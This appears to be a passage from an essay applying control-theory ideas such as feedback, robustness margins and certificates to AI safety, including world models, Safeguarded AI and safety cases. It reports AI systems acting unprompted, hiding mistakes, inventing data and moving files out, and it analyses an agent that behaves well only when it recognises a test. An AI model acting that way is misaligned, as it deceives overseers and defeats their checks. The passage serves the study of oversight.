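The best reply is that feedback can work with a poor model. Recht (2026), in *Small World Models*, points out that systems that behave very differently on their own can behave alike under feedback. For example, without control, a state of 1 grows to nearly 14,000 after 100 steps in the plant x⁺ = 1.1x + u and shrinks to about 0.00003 in the plant x⁺ = 0.9x + u. With the feedback u = −x, both reach a hundredth of their starting size in two steps. A rough model of an agent may therefore be enough if a supervisor sees every step and can correct it in time. The reply is weaker for irreversible actions, such as publishing a secret.

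There is also no agreed distance between behaviours or between prompts. Engineers measure plant errors in decibels and degrees, and pixel changes have a size too. Adding the word "not" to an instruction changes one word and reverses its meaning, while a complete rewording may change nothing. Perplexity cannot serve as the missing distance because it is an average. Suppose that two models differ only on one piece of text in a million, where the second has a penalty 10 higher. Their average losses then differ by 0.00001, compared with 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76, yet that rare case might be the one in which the second model deletes a customer's files. (Pachocki proposes perplexity as a scale of capability and does not claim that it measures conduct.)

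Control engineers once faced a similar problem. Rohrs's true plant closely matched its model for slow signals, but high-gain feedback destabilised only the true plant. The ν-gap eventually gave engineers a distance between plants that accounts for feedback. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that researchers should redefine stability, robustness and sensitivity for systems learned from data. The introductory part of their programme sets out what such definitions must cover. A usable measure of distance between two agents would be a further step.

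Nobody has a complete specification of acceptable conduct for a learned AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally. DT Next reports about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems acted without instructions. The systems tried to breach organisations, hid mistakes, invented data, tried to message other chatbots and moved files onto the open internet. A developer can forbid each of these behaviours after seeing it, but cannot use the list to predict the next one.

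An incomplete specification can still be valuable. The gain and phase margins of 1975 could not alone prevent an actuator from reaching its maximum speed, but checking them exposed many dangerous designs. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites seL4, a small operating system core whose developers proved that its code meets a formal specification. seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Its specification covers what the core does but not whether the helicopter flies sensibly.

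People who talk to an agent can also change their approach when one attempt fails. The bound in an H-infinity certificate already covers an adversary who adapts in this way, but learned systems have no such bound. The policies in the 2026 double-pendulum experiments fell in 78 percent of trials once the force slightly exceeded their training cap, and someone trying to mislead a language model does not have to stay within a cap. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

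One answer is to limit what the agent can do, which is easier to define than what people can say to it. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it isolates them in sandboxes and virtual machines. This isolation resembles a hard limit on an actuator, which holds whatever the controller commands. It protects less once customers use the agent, because many useful tasks need the access that the sandbox removes, so after deployment OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on system-level controls.

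Unlike an aircraft, an agent that can tell a test from real work can behave well only in the test. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks but recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves well in those. It then fails in 0.1 percent of tests, so about half the time it passes all 688 trials of the earlier sampling example. Restoring that example's 99.9 percent confidence takes about 6,900 trials, and if the agent recognises every test, no number of trials is enough.

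Under the September guidelines, OpenAI's teams should track whether a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. On 16 November 2026 the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine four claims, including that developers could detect any reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards. Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings, which may reveal what their behaviour does not show. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September.

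Observing real use is the closest parallel to the X-29's flight tests. OpenAI monitors its frontier models in most internal and external deployments, including every internal deployment where they use tools. An agent cannot gain by behaving well only in tests if the monitor also sees its real work. But nobody planted the misbehaviour in real tasks, so nobody knows how much the monitor has missed. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

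### Guaranteed safe AI and the trouble with world models

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to supply the missing entries in the table. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. It may combine several models and can include uncertainty that can't be expressed as probabilities.

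They argue for this effort by pointing first to the limits of testing and then to the history of engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. They credit a deeper theory of structures with reducing failures to under 0.4 percent per decade. Theory was probably not the only cause, since materials, inspection and safety factors also improved. Still, the comparison supports their view that society can demand a stated level of safety from developers.

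The main objection concerns the world model. Recht does not discuss the proposal, but in *Reticulating Splines* he writes about robot simulators that a model has to be perfect in exactly the right places, and that an engineer usually cannot know those places in advance. In one driving study, a simple, inaccurate model did as well as a more accurate one, so more detail does not always help.

Data may not resolve the uncertainty either, because engineers rarely run an expensive robot without its low-level controller. For a plant x⁺ = ax + bu with feedback u = −x, the measurements determine only a − b. A plant with a = 1.2 and b = 1 and another with a = 1.7 and b = 1.5 both give 0.2, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. If an engineer lowers the feedback gain to 0.4, the first plant multiplies its state by 0.8 at each step and converges, while the second multiplies it by 1.1 and diverges.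 An agent observed only inside a monitored sandbox presents a similar problem for anyone who wants to predict its behavior outside.

Defenders can answer that the guarantee does not need one exact model. Testing the lower gain against a set of models that includes both plants would show that it is unsafe. But larger sets lead to more conservative decisions, and a set wide enough to include everything people might do in response to an agent could rule out almost any useful action. The proposal is therefore most convincing where the environment is simple enough to describe.

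The programme set up to test these ideas has moved in that direction. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, launched Safeguarded AI in 2024. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it would drop the phase devoted to specialised machine learning. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected newer models to acquire most of the needed skills anyway, and thought he would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants.

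By May 2026, ARIA had moved the £18 million reserved for that phase into tools for modelling and proof, according to Ammann, who now directs the programme. Ammann calls timely international agreement on a gatekeeper "less likely". The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and runs until the end of 2027. The tools are fully funded. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists a call for applications whose latest round closed on 31 October 2026, and from which the agency expected to fund a few projects.

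The new direction fits the table. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Its program code serves as the nominal model, all possible network traffic can be the uncertainty set, and a small trusted program can check the proof. AI agents may write both the code and the proof without being trusted, because a faulty proof fails the check. The guarantee covers what the agents make but not their general conduct. Ammann adds that people must still carefully audit the specifications and assumptions, since most of the remaining trust is placed in them.

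Ammann also proposes certificates for neural controllers, in which a second neural network would learn a Lyapunov function and a small checker would verify it. This extends the method in the table's second column to power grids and similar systems, where the physics is known even if the controller is hard to analyse.

### Control theory for alignment

Others want to apply control theory to the AI system itself. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue intended goals, relies too much on observations of particular models and should adopt formal control theory. Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers, from computer hardware through training and behaviour to public policy. Engineers could design a controller for each layer and state what that controller guarantees to the layer above.

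A small model illustrates the idea. The weights w of a language model change at each training step by an update u and random noise ξ, and a measured behaviour y, such as a toxicity score, is a weighted sum of the weights plus noise:

w⁺ = w − u + ξ, y = cᵀw + v.

Perrier assumes that c is known and suggests using LQG control to estimate and regulate the weights. In the simplest version, there is one weight, the target is zero, and each update removes half the error implied by the measurement. If the true value of c is r times the assumed value, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − r/2. Training converges for r between 0 and 4, a generous upper margin of 12 dB. If r is negative, each update increases the error. In a real network, the effect of a weight on toxicity can change sign from one prompt to another, so a fixed c is a strong assumption. Doyle's example showed that LQG does not guarantee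 a safety factor.

Perrier anticipates part of this criticism in *Out of Control*, where a guarantee about outputs must allow for both the randomness of the model's answers and the remaining error in its identified weights. Perrier also lists H-infinity methods for bounded model errors, and argues that high-probability bounds are more practical for language models than absolute ones. The H-infinity methods would apply once somebody had measured a bound on the error in c. The paper offers a way to locate such unknowns, but the bound has to come from experiments.

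Ullrich and colleagues are more cautious, giving three reasons why control theory does not transfer directly to AI: its models are explicit equations while neural networks are implicit, AI covers far more kinds of problem, and control systems influence their surroundings while AI systems are mostly exposed to theirs. The third reason is weaker for agents, which act on the world and respond to the results. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) treats agents as part of a feedback loop and defines five levels of agency, from a fixed control law to an agent that designs its own control system and objectives while running. As agency increases, the loop comes to include delays and switching between controllers.

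Both effects can be calculated when the plant is known. An agent that takes half a second to decide would destabilise the faster antenna loop from the first section but not the slower one. Switching between control rules can also cause instability, even when each rule is stable alone. Suppose one rule turns the state (a, b) into (2b, 0) and another turns it into (0, 2a). Either rule alone brings any state to zero within two steps. An agent that alternates between them, starting with the second, turns (1, 0) into (0, 2) and then (4, 0), so the state grows fourfold every two steps. A designer who only tests each rule separately can miss this growth.

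The most developed uses keep the learned part inside a conventional system. *The CASE Framework* (2026) surveys industrial designs in which a language model proposes actions, a simulation checks them, and control passes to a conservative fallback or a human operator if the model runs out of attempts. In a talk announced by Princeton University in February 2026, Naira Hovakimyan described learned planners that run above a low-level controller with ordinary gain and phase margins. In *Adaptive Control with AI*, a talk announcement from Ashoka University, the speakers report that in their field tests on ground vehicles and cranes, such a system survived disturbances four times stronger than anticipated. These designs work because the vehicle or crane still has a physical model, so they do little for an agent that sends emails or writes contracts.

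### Safety cases as a test of the margin analogy

An aircraft's stability margin has a unit, a required value that the authorities set before design begins, a method of calculation and a measurement in flight. OpenAI's September guidelines can be compared with the margin on each point. They would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, ideally a safety case, which is an organised argument from evidence about risk. The case covers the model's training, containment and monitoring.

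The procedures resemble those of a flight test. The reviewers include a senior research manager, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run, according to 卜. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. A newly found weakness that could invalidate the argument triggers a plan to pause all affected runs. The X-29 team had a similar rule for unexpected flight data.

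The X-29 team, however, compared a measured margin with a predicted one, and the safety case has no equivalent of the prediction. The guidelines ask for monitoring that catches a high share of known types of misalignment. That share can be measured, but only for known types, and reviewers who disagree about unknown ones have no calculation to settle it. Because the X-59 requirement was numerical, anyone can see how far the engineers relaxed it, whereas a safety argument made only in words can weaken from one training run to the next without anyone noticing.

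OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. David Robinson, a former employee who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, disagrees about how much rigour is needed. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he argued in October 2026 that AI laboratories should resemble nuclear plants and busy airports, with redundant protection against human error. The rigour may be both necessary and not yet possible, in which case the aviation precedent implies waiting. OpenAI did pause internal training and hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in the autumn of 2026. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

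The company's next proposal is closer to a margin. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until the ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a defined milestone. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive backs the idea, though The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to it. OpenAI says the first threshold should depend mainly on whether developers can still monitor the model.

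Stein's rule for unstable aircraft has the same form, since it compares how hard the plant is to control with how much the controller can do. Both of Stein's quantities are in radians per second, and Bode's integral connects them. But perplexity and monitorability have no common unit, and no known law relates them, so developers would have to find the safe ratio by experimenting on models whose capabilities they cannot fully predict.
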